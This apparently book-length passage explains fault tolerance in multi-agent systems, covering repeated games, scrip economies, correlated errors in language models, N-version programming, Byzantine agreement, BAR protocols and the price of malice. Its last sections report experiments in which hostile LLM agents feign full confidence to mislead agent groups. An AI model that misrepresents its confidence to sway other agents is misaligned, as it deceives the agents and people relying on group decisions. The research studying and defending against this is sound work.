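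*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) assumes a small probability that one player is a machine that plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The paper shows that the number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the probability of the machine but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in almost every round.

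A simple comparison shows why a small probability can matter so much. Suppose that agent B thinks there is a 1% chance that A plays tit-for-tat, and fears that A will otherwise defect from the start. B considers two strategies for the remaining N rounds:

1. If B always defects, it gets $5 and then $1 a round from a tit-for-tat machine, or N + 4 dollars in total. From an A that always defects, it gets N dollars.
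2. If B cooperates until A defects, it gets 3N dollars from a tit-for-tat machine. From an A that always defects, it gets N − 1 dollars, because it loses $1 in the first round.

Cooperating gains B 2N − 4 dollars in the 1% case and loses B $1 in the 99% case, so it is better when at least 52 rounds remain. If A is working, it benefits from B's cooperation and knows that B will stop cooperating once A reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat machine, so it imitates the machine until near the end.

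The result depends on what the faulty type does. If the machine cooperated unconditionally, B would earn most by always defecting against it, and cooperation would collapse. A modeller who adds "a 1% chance of a bug" therefore can't predict the outcome without specifying the bug. The result also implies that an owner who convincingly proved that an agent could not contain the tit-for-tat rule might leave both principals worse off.

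Obedient agents can have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues cite research in which some players follow a rule to punish defectors, even when doing so leaves them worse off. As long as such players exist, the others do best to cooperate, so almost nobody defects and the punishers rarely suffer that loss.

### Hoarders and altruists in systems of virtual money

Abraham and colleagues suggest designing for particular kinds of odd behaviour when those kinds are common, instead of for every conceivable fault. Their example is a *scrip system*, in which agents pay each other for services in virtual money. An agent that needs a service pays one dollar to a volunteer, who loses a little utility by doing the work. The money is useful only for buying services, and agents prefer benefits now to later, so in a natural equilibrium each agent volunteers only while its savings are below some threshold.

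The operator has to decide how much money to issue. Suppose that 100 agents each volunteer only while they hold less than $5. If the operator issues very little, many agents will have no money when they need a service. If it issues $500, everyone can reach $5, and then nobody will work. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, call this a "monetary crash" and show that welfare is highest when the money supply is just below the level that causes one. The longer journal version, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012), expresses the best money supply as a ratio of money to agents.

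Two faulty types are especially likely here. An *altruist* works for nothing, as an agent might if its billing code failed. A *hoarder* keeps working and saving far beyond a sensible threshold, as an agent might if someone entered the wrong threshold. Kash and colleagues found that a few altruists may improve welfare, but too many can cause a crash. Hoarders generally reduce welfare but help prevent crashes.

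The example with 100 agents shows how this can happen. Suppose the operator has issued $400. If altruists do much of the work for free, the other agents need less money and might save only $3 each. The average holding is $4, so everyone can reach the new threshold, and paid work stops. If instead ten hoarders save $20 each, they take $200 out of circulation and leave the other 90 agents with about $2.20 each, so more of them run out. But if the operator had issued $500 by mistake, the same hoarding would leave the others with about $3.33 each, still below their $5 threshold, and the system would keep working.

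An operator who sets the money supply to the optimum for rational agents therefore leaves little margin for error, because the optimum is next to the level at which the system crashes. Generous faults are more dangerous there than selfish ones, so a designer who worried only about greed would miss the greater danger. The operator can look for both kinds of fault, since Kash and colleagues also show how to infer agents' characteristics from how money is distributed among them.

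### Independent faults and shared faults

The faults discussed so far each belong to a single agent. A *shared fault* is one defect present in several agents, so that they fail together. Suppose a system has 20 agents, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, and breaks if seven or more are faulty. (Many protocols for tolerating arbitrary faults require fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty.) If the faults are independent, the chance that the system breaks is about 7 in 10 billion. If all 20 agents run the same software and share its one possible fault, the chance is 1%.

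Most real systems are somewhere in between. The next table assumes that the agents are divided equally among several language models, that each model has a 1% chance of a fault affecting all its agents, and that faults in different models are independent:

| Models in use | Agents on each | Chance that at least seven agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 2% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 2 | About 2 in a million |
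| 20 | 1 | About 7 in 10 billion |

Using two models instead of one doubles the chance that the system breaks, because a fault in either model is enough to break it. Diversity helps only when each group has fewer than seven agents.

A small risk of a shared fault can break a system more often than a larger risk of independent faults. If each agent has a 0.9% chance of a private fault and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault common to all, the system breaks about 0.1% of the time. That is more than a million times as often as if all faults were independent, even though nine tenths of each agent's risk is independent.

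Shared faults can be safer than independent faults of the same frequency when one failure is enough to ruin the outcome. In the bargaining game, a single departure causes all the damage. If 99 other agents each have an independent 1% risk of leaving, there is a 63% chance that at least one leaves. If they share a single 1% risk, the chance is only 1%, and the expected payoff from staying is 1.98. Shared faults are dangerous when a system can absorb a few failures but not many.

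### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious way to avoid shared faults is to have several teams write the same program separately. In *N-version programming*, the system runs all of their versions and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more.

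Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

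Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Differences between the two universities did not explain the common faults, since in a preliminary analysis every one appeared in versions from both. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because researchers had already debugged it in an earlier experiment.

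Agents with no code in common can still fail together if the same cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 20 unrelated agents each err on 0.5% of ordinary cases and 50% of hard ones, that 1% of cases are hard, and that the agents' errors are independent within each kind of case. Each agent's overall error rate is about 1%. In a hard case, there is a 94% chance that at least seven agents err, so at least seven err together in about 0.94% of all cases, almost as often as if all 20 shared a single fault.

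Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that some of the method's proponents had described their work inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those, 27 never failed in the million further tests. But on 429 of these tests two or more programs failed, compared with an expected 115.

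The most common shared mistake was again geometric. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially if the points are nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in programs in different languages and from different coding tools.

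Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been 173. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Two or more programs also failed together on 419 tests in each of the three languages, so voting seems to have removed the isolated faults and left the shared ones.

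*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, many of them small or old. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, where a system most needs a backup.

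### Correlated errors in language models

In these experiments, people or models wrote the programs in advance. When agents rely on language models for each decision, the models' errors matter directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

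Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But even among models from different companies, the more accurate ones had more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A modeller cannot assume that models from different companies have independent faults.

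Nogueira and colleagues reported a seemingly contradictory result, that stronger models' failure patterns on their programming problems were less similar to other models'. But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail on the same tests more often than chance would predict. The first measure is more useful for a market in which identical errors push prices in the same direction, and the second is better for a system that fails whenever too many agents are wrong, whatever their answers.

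Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. Some agreement is reasonable, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has few other chances of an interview.

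Similar errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

On some questions every model is wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines how often this happens with 67 leading models. In open-ended mathematics and programming, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from the correlation between pairs of models. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always correct, probably because some model will pick the right option by luck. A modeller who needs to know how often many agents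 fail together should therefore count those failures directly where possible, rather than estimate them from pairs.

For forecasts, the relevant question is how far the errors move together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging

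n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. It would be a mistake to treat all of it as a shared fault.

### Diversity or accuracy

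Someone who wants fewer joint failures can choose agents with less similar errors or agents with fewer errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for comparing the two. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

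For two models with equal error rates, this gives:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Halving the error rate reduces joint failures much more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues used a statistical tool to read models' judgements from their internal activity, and observed this fall in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another such tool it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Replacing an agent with a less accurate one to increase diversity can therefore make joint failures more common.

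Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

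### Building shared faults into a simulation

A modeller can represent all this by sampling faults in layers. In each run of a simulation, the modeller first decides at random whether each shared component, such as a language model or a price feed, has a fault that affects every agent using it. The modeller then gives each agent its own chance of a private fault. Harder situations should also raise every agent's error rate, because agents that share no component can still go wrong in the same places.

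When one agent errs, the simulated agents should also update their beliefs about others that run the same software. Suppose that 20 agents run the same software, that there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes all of them err every time, and that each otherwise errs 1% of the time. When one of them errs, the probability that the other 19 are broken rises from 1% to about 50%. A trading partner that dismisses the error as isolated may end up dealing with 19 broken agents, but if it stops dealing with the whole group, it may lose 19 good partners. It can usually tell whether the fault is shared by making one small trade with another agent from the group, since a correct response would rule out the shared fault.

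## Planning for arbitrary behaviour by a few agents

A modeller can assign a probability only to faults that somebody has thought of, and nobody at Knight Capital had thought of Power Peg starting up again. The alternative is to assume that at most t of the n agents are faulty, and to look for guarantees that hold whatever the faulty agents do. A fault that can produce any behaviour is called a *Byzantine fault*. The agent may crash, send false data, tell different agents different things, or happen to do whatever hurts the others most.

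The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In their story, generals who communicate by messenger must agree on a plan, even though some of them are traitors.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one fault

Suppose a coordinator tells two trading agents to buy or to sell. Working traders must always act alike, and they must obey the coordinator if it works. The traders tell each other which order they received. Agent 1 received "buy", but agent 2 reports that it received "sell".

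Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 is misreporting or the coordinator gave two different orders, because it sees the same messages in both cases. If agent 2 is faulty, agent 1 has to obey the coordinator and buy, so it must buy whenever it sees these messages. But if the coordinator is faulty, the same reasoning requires agent 2 to sell, so the two working agents do different things.

Adding a third trader solves the problem. Each trader passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it has seen. If the coordinator is faulty, the traders all see the same three orders and reach the same decision. If one trader is faulty, the other two outvote it. Lamport and his co-authors proved that agreement requires more than 3t agents when t of them may be faulty, so tolerating one faulty agent requires four agents in total and tolerating ten requires 31.

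Unforgeable signatures remove this limit if messages always arrive on time, because agent 2 can no longer invent an order. The limit returns if messages can be delayed indefinitely. An agent can then wait for only n − t replies, since the t faulty agents may never answer. But the missing replies may be from slow agents rather than faulty ones, so t of the replies it has may be false. The n − 2t true replies outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3t.

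### Why selfish agents break the limit

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, point out that it is not safe to assume a limit on the number of faulty agents when the agents have different owners, because every agent may gain by departing from the protocol. A network of 100 agents can tolerate 33 faults, but if they behaved like Gnutella's users, about 70 would count as faulty.

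Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *A Theory of BAR Games*, show how this can defeat a protocol that is correct by the traditional standard. The protocol, designed by Danny Dolev and Ray Strong, lets a leader broadcast a value so that all working agents accept the same one. The leader signs the value and sends it to everyone. Each agent that receives a new value adds its signature and forwards the message to everyone who has not yet signed. This continues for t + 1 rounds.

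With ten agents and at most two faults, an agent that receives a value from the leader should forward it to the eight others. A selfish agent can save money by sending it to only two. It assumes that at least one of those two and the leader works and will send the value to everybody. But if every working agent reasons like this, nobody sends the value to everybody, and the two faulty agents can make the others accept different values. The system can then fail with only the two faults it was designed for, because the eight working agents send too few messages.

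### Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, approached the problem from economics. His faulty player has ordinary preferences, which the others know, but fails to act on them. This is close to the idea of a buggy agent whose apparent interest is correct. The other players know that at most t players are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do. (Eliaz writes k for this number.)

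A set of actions a\* is a *t-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium* if, for every agent i, every group T of at most t other agents, every alternative action aᵢ and all possible actions a_T of the group,

uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a_T, a\*_rest) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a_T, a\*_rest).

Each agent's action must therefore remain a best response whichever agents are faulty and whatever they do, as long as the rest follow the equilibrium. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when t = 0, and when t = n − 1 it requires every agent's action to be a dominant strategy.

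Bidding one's true value in a second-price auction meets this condition for any number of faults. But Eliaz notes that a single bidder who bids too much can still win the item instead of the person who values it most, as the bidder with the unit error did. He therefore adds a requirement about outcomes. A mechanism *implements* a rule for choosing outcomes if its fault-tolerant equilibria produce exactly the outcomes the rule selects, and if the outcome is still one the rule selects when up to t agents depart from the equilibrium.

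Eliaz proved that such a mechanism exists if there are at least three agents, if t < n/2 − 1, and if the rule has two properties:

- *No veto power.* The rule accepts any outcome that at least n − 1 agents like best.
- *t-monotonicity.* Suppose that a change in preferences makes the rule reject an outcome c that it used to accept. Then there must be another outcome b, and at least t + 1 agents who all used to like c at least as much as b, one or more of whom now prefer b.

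The second property ensures that an outcome never depends on the preferences of so few agents that they might all be faulty. For example, suppose the rule is "accept anything that somebody likes best" and only one of three agents prefers a to b. If that agent changes its mind, the rule stops accepting a. A designer who has to allow for one fault cannot rely on that agent's announcement.

The limit on t allows one fault among five agents, three among ten and 48 among 100. For large groups, it allows more faults than the one-third limit because every agent reports to a single trusted planner and so cannot tell different agents different things.

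The mechanism in Eliaz's proof asks each agent to announce everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With five agents and at most one fault, it works as follows:

1. If at least four agents announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and the rule accepts that outcome for those preferences, the planner adopts it. One faulty agent cannot prevent this.
2. If exactly three agents agree in this way and the other two jointly propose something else, the two win, but only if their proposal would be no better for either of them under the preferences that the majority announced. At least one challenger is working, and it has no reason to challenge a majority that is telling the truth.
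3. In any other case, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome. This discourages agents from settling on a disagreement, since anyone who dislikes the result could have named a higher number.

The theorem is hard to apply to real software because it assumes that agents know each other's preferences, and bidders in a sealed auction usually do not. The mechanism can also have ordinary Nash equilibria with bad outcomes. Eliaz argues that these equilibria are unlikely to last, because they require each agent to guess what the others believe about the faulty agents.

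### Resilience, immunity and robustness

An equilibrium can be fault-tolerant in Eliaz's sense and still leave working agents much worse off. The unit error in the second-price auction cost the rival's principal its whole surplus, although the rival bid optimally. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern introduced a stricter standard in 2006. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, by Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, gives formal definitions, which we simplify below by leaving out the agents' private information.

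Let uᵢ(σ) be agent i's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies σ, and let (τ_T, σ_−T) mean that the agents in group T switch to strategies τ while the others keep following σ.

- σ is *k-resilient* if no group K of at most k agents can all gain by deviating together. That is, no τ gives uᵢ(τ_K, σ_−K) > uᵢ(σ) for every i in K.
- σ is *t-immune* if no group T of at most t agents can make anyone else worse off. That is, uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every τ and every i outside T.
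- σ is *(k, t)-robust* if it is t-immune and if, whatever any t agents do, no k others can all gain by deviating. That is, for any separate groups K and T of these sizes, no τ gives uᵢ(τ_K, τ_T, σ_rest) > uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) for every i in K.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate resilience with a game in which each agent chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that deviates alone gets nothing, but it is not 2-resilient. By contrast, the group bargaining game has an equilibrium that is resilient to coalitions but not even 1-immune.

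Robustness requires resilience and immunity, and it also rules out any deviation that benefits the deviators only because a faulty agent happens to help them, or only because they know which agents are faulty.

Some equilibria are robust only with the help of a *mediator*, a trusted party that collects private information and tells each agent what to do. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern worked out how many agents it takes to replace the mediator with messages among themselves:

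| What the agents can use | Condition | Agents needed when k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Messages, known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography, if small gains from deviating are acceptable | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and trusted public keys, if small gains are acceptable | n > k + t | 3 |

With k = 0, the first condition becomes the classical n > 3t. A group that does not meet a condition may still succeed in some games, but not in all.

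### Why costly messages rule out robustness

These positive results assume that an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome, and not on how many messages it sends. If messages cost anything at all, no useful protocol can be (1, 1)-robust, however many agents there are. Clement and colleagues proved an early version of this result. Abraham and colleagues give the argument in a simple form:

1. Suppose that a protocol is useful, tolerates one fault and is (1, 1)-robust. It needs some communication, so in some run an agent i sends the first message, to an agent j.
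2. Suppose that j has a fault that keeps it silent throughout. Robustness requires that the protocol still be a best response for i.
3. Let i follow the protocol except that it never writes to j. Since j does nothing with its messages, and i cannot prove to anyone what it sent, the other agents behave exactly as before and the outcome is the same.
4. Agent i gets the same benefit and saves the cost of the message. The protocol was therefore not a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

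In the only robust equilibrium left, nobody sends anything. This argument depends on the assumption that sending a message reduces the sender's utility. Clement and colleagues show that without this assumption, even the Dolev–Strong broadcast is robust.

The fault in this argument is an ordinary crash. The standard is so hard to meet because it requires each agent's choice to be the best one in hindsight. Suppose a reply is worth $1, a message costs 1 cent, and 1% of partners have crashed. Sending the message gains the sender 98 cents on average, but in 1% of cases the sender would have been better off saving the cent, so sending is not robust.

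Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, compare this standard to demanding that car insurance be the best choice whether or not anyone steals the car. They then ask whether agents could avoid regret if they knew more about the faults:

- *The agents know who is faulty, but not what the faulty agents will do.* A regret-free equilibrium then has to exclude the faulty agents completely. Even that fails if a faulty agent might reward whoever writes to it by more than the cost of a message, because ignoring it could then be a mistake too.
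- *The agents know what the faulty agents will do, but not who they are.* If the fault is a crash at the start, no useful equilibrium exists. If the crash comes at a known later time, nobody writes after that time. The last agent due to write before it then has no reason to do so, and cooperation unravels back to the start.

One solution is to ignore small gains from deviating. Abraham and colleagues describe a live-streaming system in which no agent can gain more than 10% by deviating. They consider it realistic to ignore gains of this size because an agent's owner would have to write or install new software to deviate, and that software might have its own bugs.

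### Guarding against the worst case

Aiyer and colleagues change what counts as a best response. Their model has three kinds of agent: Byzantine, altruistic and rational, or BAR. Their "altruistic" agents are the obedient agents described earlier. A rational agent assumes that t faulty agents are present and will do whatever hurts it most. It therefore chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff:

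maximise over σᵢ the minimum of uᵢ(σᵢ, τ_T, σ_rest) over all groups T and strategies τ.

An agent that plans for the worst case will send every message, even to a partner that may be dead. Suppose there are 11 agents, of which up to three may be faulty. When an agent's turn comes to propose something, it needs replies from seven of the other ten, so it can succeed if three stay silent but not if four do. If it has failed to send a message that a working agent expected, that agent ignores it, and three faulty agents could then block its proposal.

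Aiyer and colleagues used this principle to build BAR-B, a backup service in which participants store encrypted pieces of each other's files. They had three groups of users in mind: 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations.

An agent that accepts a piece of data signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and its signed reply prove that it misbehaved, and the others expel it. A failure to reply is harder to prove, so an agent can send its request through a record that all the agents keep jointly, which lets the group confirm that no answer came. The design also removes small temptations. For example, an agent that claims not to have received a proposal in time has to send a message at least as long as the proposal, so lying does not save bandwidth.

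Expelling an agent for losing data would be harsh if its disk had merely failed. BAR-B therefore gives each participant a few spare identities, for example three at the start and another every two years. A participant can use one to rejoin after a crash and recover its files.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The number of agents is at least 3t + 2. The extra agent is necessary because the agent that makes a proposal has a stake in the result, so it takes no part in the later steps.
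- A trusted authority controls who may join, so nobody can create extra identities at will.
- Rational agents do not collude. The model counts agents that do as Byzantine.
- The benefit of the service far exceeds its cost, and rational agents follow the protocol whenever it is an equilibrium.

On ordinary computers of 2005, 11 agents stored 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieved them in 90. Recovering the data after losing a disk took just under six minutes. The joint record handled about 15 requests a second. Each decision took up to 60 milliseconds with five agents and up to 175 milliseconds with 23. A well-known system that guards only against faults took 15 milliseconds on slower machines. Aiyer and colleagues blame the difference mainly on the digital signatures that their protocol needs. Most of these measurements come from runs without faults, so the evidence that the data survive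 three failures comes more from the design and its proofs than from the tests.

### Why this caution suits sabotage better than bugs

Unlike a saboteur, who looks for the most harmful action, a buggy agent takes it only by accident. Wong and colleagues note that faults are unlikely to always occur in the worst possible way, and that an agent willing to take risks will probably do better on average.

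This weakens both the guarantee and the model's realism, because the protocol works only if rational agents are as cautious as the model assumes. In the group of 11, suppose an agent believes that each of the others is silent 1% of the time, independently. If it offends one working agent by skipping a message, it misses the seven replies it needs only when at least three of the other nine are silent, which happens about once in 12,500 turns. Skipping the message may well be worth that risk. BAR-B also has a blacklist for agents that skip messages, but one offended agent cannot put anyone on it without the help of t faulty ones.

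Wong and colleagues analyse a similar game in which agents exchange messages every round and benefit only if enough others write to them. The benefit has to be large enough to stop agents from skipping messages. With 11 agents, three of them faulty, seven messages needed, possible coalitions of two, and payoffs that lose 10% of their value each round, their formulas give:

| What rational agents expect of the faulty ones | Benefit per round that guarantees cooperation |
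|---|---|
| The worst possible behaviour | 33 times the cost of a message |
| A 10% chance of crashing each round | About 240,000 times |
| A 1% chance of crashing each round | About 240 million times |

The last two figures greatly overestimate what agents would need. Wong and colleagues did not try to make their conditions tight, and their calculation ignores how crashes accumulate over time. But the direction makes sense, because snubbing a working agent is dangerous only if the faulty agents fall silent too. Agents therefore have less reason to cooperate when they expect fewer crashes.

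A modeller who knows which faults are likely can instead give agents realistic beliefs about those faults, as in the faulty-types approach described earlier. Abraham and colleagues warn that if the faulty agents do something the model does not include, the rational agents' strategy may be "painfully far from a best response".

### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures how much harm a few hostile agents do to a system of selfish ones. Its *price of malice* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium with t hostile agents, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium with none. A price of 2 means that the hostile agents double the worst-equilibrium cost.

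They apply it to computers on a grid. Each owner can buy protection from a virus at a cost of 1, or go without and lose L if infected. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all the unprotected computers connected to it. Hostile owners claim to have protection but do not. A computer whose security software has silently failed to install would look the same to the owners of neighbouring computers.

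Suppose every second column is protected in a 100 by 100 grid of computers, with L = 100. Each unprotected column has a 1% chance of catching the virus, so each owner in it expects to lose 1. Protection also costs 1, so nobody has a reason to change. The total cost is 10,000.

If nine neighbouring protected columns each contain one hostile computer, ten unprotected columns join into a single block of about 1,000 computers, each with an expected loss of about 10. The total cost nearly doubles, to about 19,100, although fewer than one computer in a thousand is hostile. With 49 hostile computers, one in each protected column, the total reaches about 257,000.

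Accidents do much less harm. If nine protected computers chosen at random had faulty software, most of them would connect only two columns, and the total cost would rise by about 19% on average instead of 91%. A modeller who used the price of malice here would greatly overestimate the effect of ordinary bugs.

The calculation assumes that owners do not know about the hostile computers. Moscibroda and colleagues show that the price of malice then grows roughly as 1 + t²/L + t³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish computers, until t reaches about half of L. If owners instead knew there were 100 hostile computers on this grid and guarded against the worst case, every selfish owner would buy protection. The total cost would be 9,900, slightly less than with no hostile computers. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "Fear Factor".

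### When size protects a system

Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, show that some games tolerate faults simply because they have many players. One class is *λ-continuous* games, in which no player can affect another's payoff much. Another is *anonymous* games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are.

Limiting each agent's influence on the others limits the harm that faulty agents can do. Suppose one agent's choice can change another's payoff by at most λ. If t agents malfunction, a working agent's payoff changes by at most tλ. The payoff from any alternative action also changes by at most tλ, so the agent's equilibrium strategy is still within 2tλ of the best it could do. In a market where no trader can affect another's payoff by more than a tenth of a cent, ten faulty traders can cost a working trader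 at most 1 cent, and it could gain at most 2 cents by changing its strategy.

One agent can have a large effect even in a system with many agents. A single departure ruins the bargaining game however large the group is, and Knight Capital's router dominated trading in some stocks even though the US market has a huge number of traders. A modeller should estimate the largest effect one agent can have on another before relying on the system's size to limit the damage.

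### Language-model groups with faulty members

Several recent experiments put faulty or hostile members into groups of LLM agents. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents in various network shapes and had them discuss ten questions from each of several tests. They report that the groups often did well even when six of the seven agents were malicious, far beyond the one-third limit. On arithmetic problems in a fully connected network, the agents' average accuracy rose from 63% before discussion to 81% afterwards, and the group's answer was right 90% of the time.

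This does not refute the classical limit. If six of the seven agents had always answered wrongly, accuracy before the discussion could not have exceeded 14%, so the "malicious" agents must often have been right. The experiment paired stronger models with weaker ones, such as GPT-4o mini with GPT-3.5 Turbo, on questions chosen to show the difference between them. More fundamentally, an agent can check arithmetic for itself, but the limit applies when an agent has to rely on others for the facts, as agent 1 did when it could not see what the coordinator had told agent 2.

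Position in the network also mattered. When all communication went through one central agent, the group correctly judged whether responses were safe 90% of the time with the honest agent in the centre, and 10% of the time with a malicious agent there.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues also designed a method that gives more weight to agents that report more confidence in their answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a hostile agent lies about its confidence. Their main groups had four strong models, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always claimed to be 100% confident. On common-sense questions in a fully connected network, the confidence method's average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

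Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores the others' answers itself. The agent discards up to three answers that it scores below its own, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this for six rounds. Average accuracy on the same questions stayed at 69.5%.

They also tested four copies of GPT-5.6-sol with three hostile agents on competition mathematics. The four copies answered every problem correctly before the discussion. Afterwards their accuracy was 10% under the confidence method and 93% under the new one. The new method limits the damage from talking to hostile agents, but in this case a majority vote without any discussion would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents were right at the start.

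Agents can struggle to agree even when none of them prefers a particular outcome. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, based on the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to settle on any number. Larger groups agreed less often even without a faulty member, and a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Groups with no faulty member also did worse when their instructions mentioned that one might be present, whereas in the virus game, fear of hostile agents could lead to better choices.

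All these experiments test particular kinds of misbehaviour, but a Byzantine guarantee has to cover every kind. Aiyer and colleagues warned in 2005 that it is not enough to test a protocol against attacks its designers thought of. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of hostile behaviour, in which the agent replays a weak model's answers with false confidence, so more inventive attackers could do more damage.

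### Telling faulty members from hostile ones

A Byzantine guarantee holds without anyone knowing whether an agent is broken or hostile. The difference matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to repair the agent or expel it.

Lee and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers, from hostile agents, which do not follow it. They assume, without testing it, that other agents cannot tell the two apart. In one experiment they kept four strong models and replaced the two weak ones with hostile agents one at a time. In the fully connected network, the majority of the non-hostile agents was right on 87% of 30 problems with one hostile agent, 83% with two and 93% with three. The hostile agents therefore did no more harm than weak ones, which is unsurprising because they were replaying a weak model's answers.

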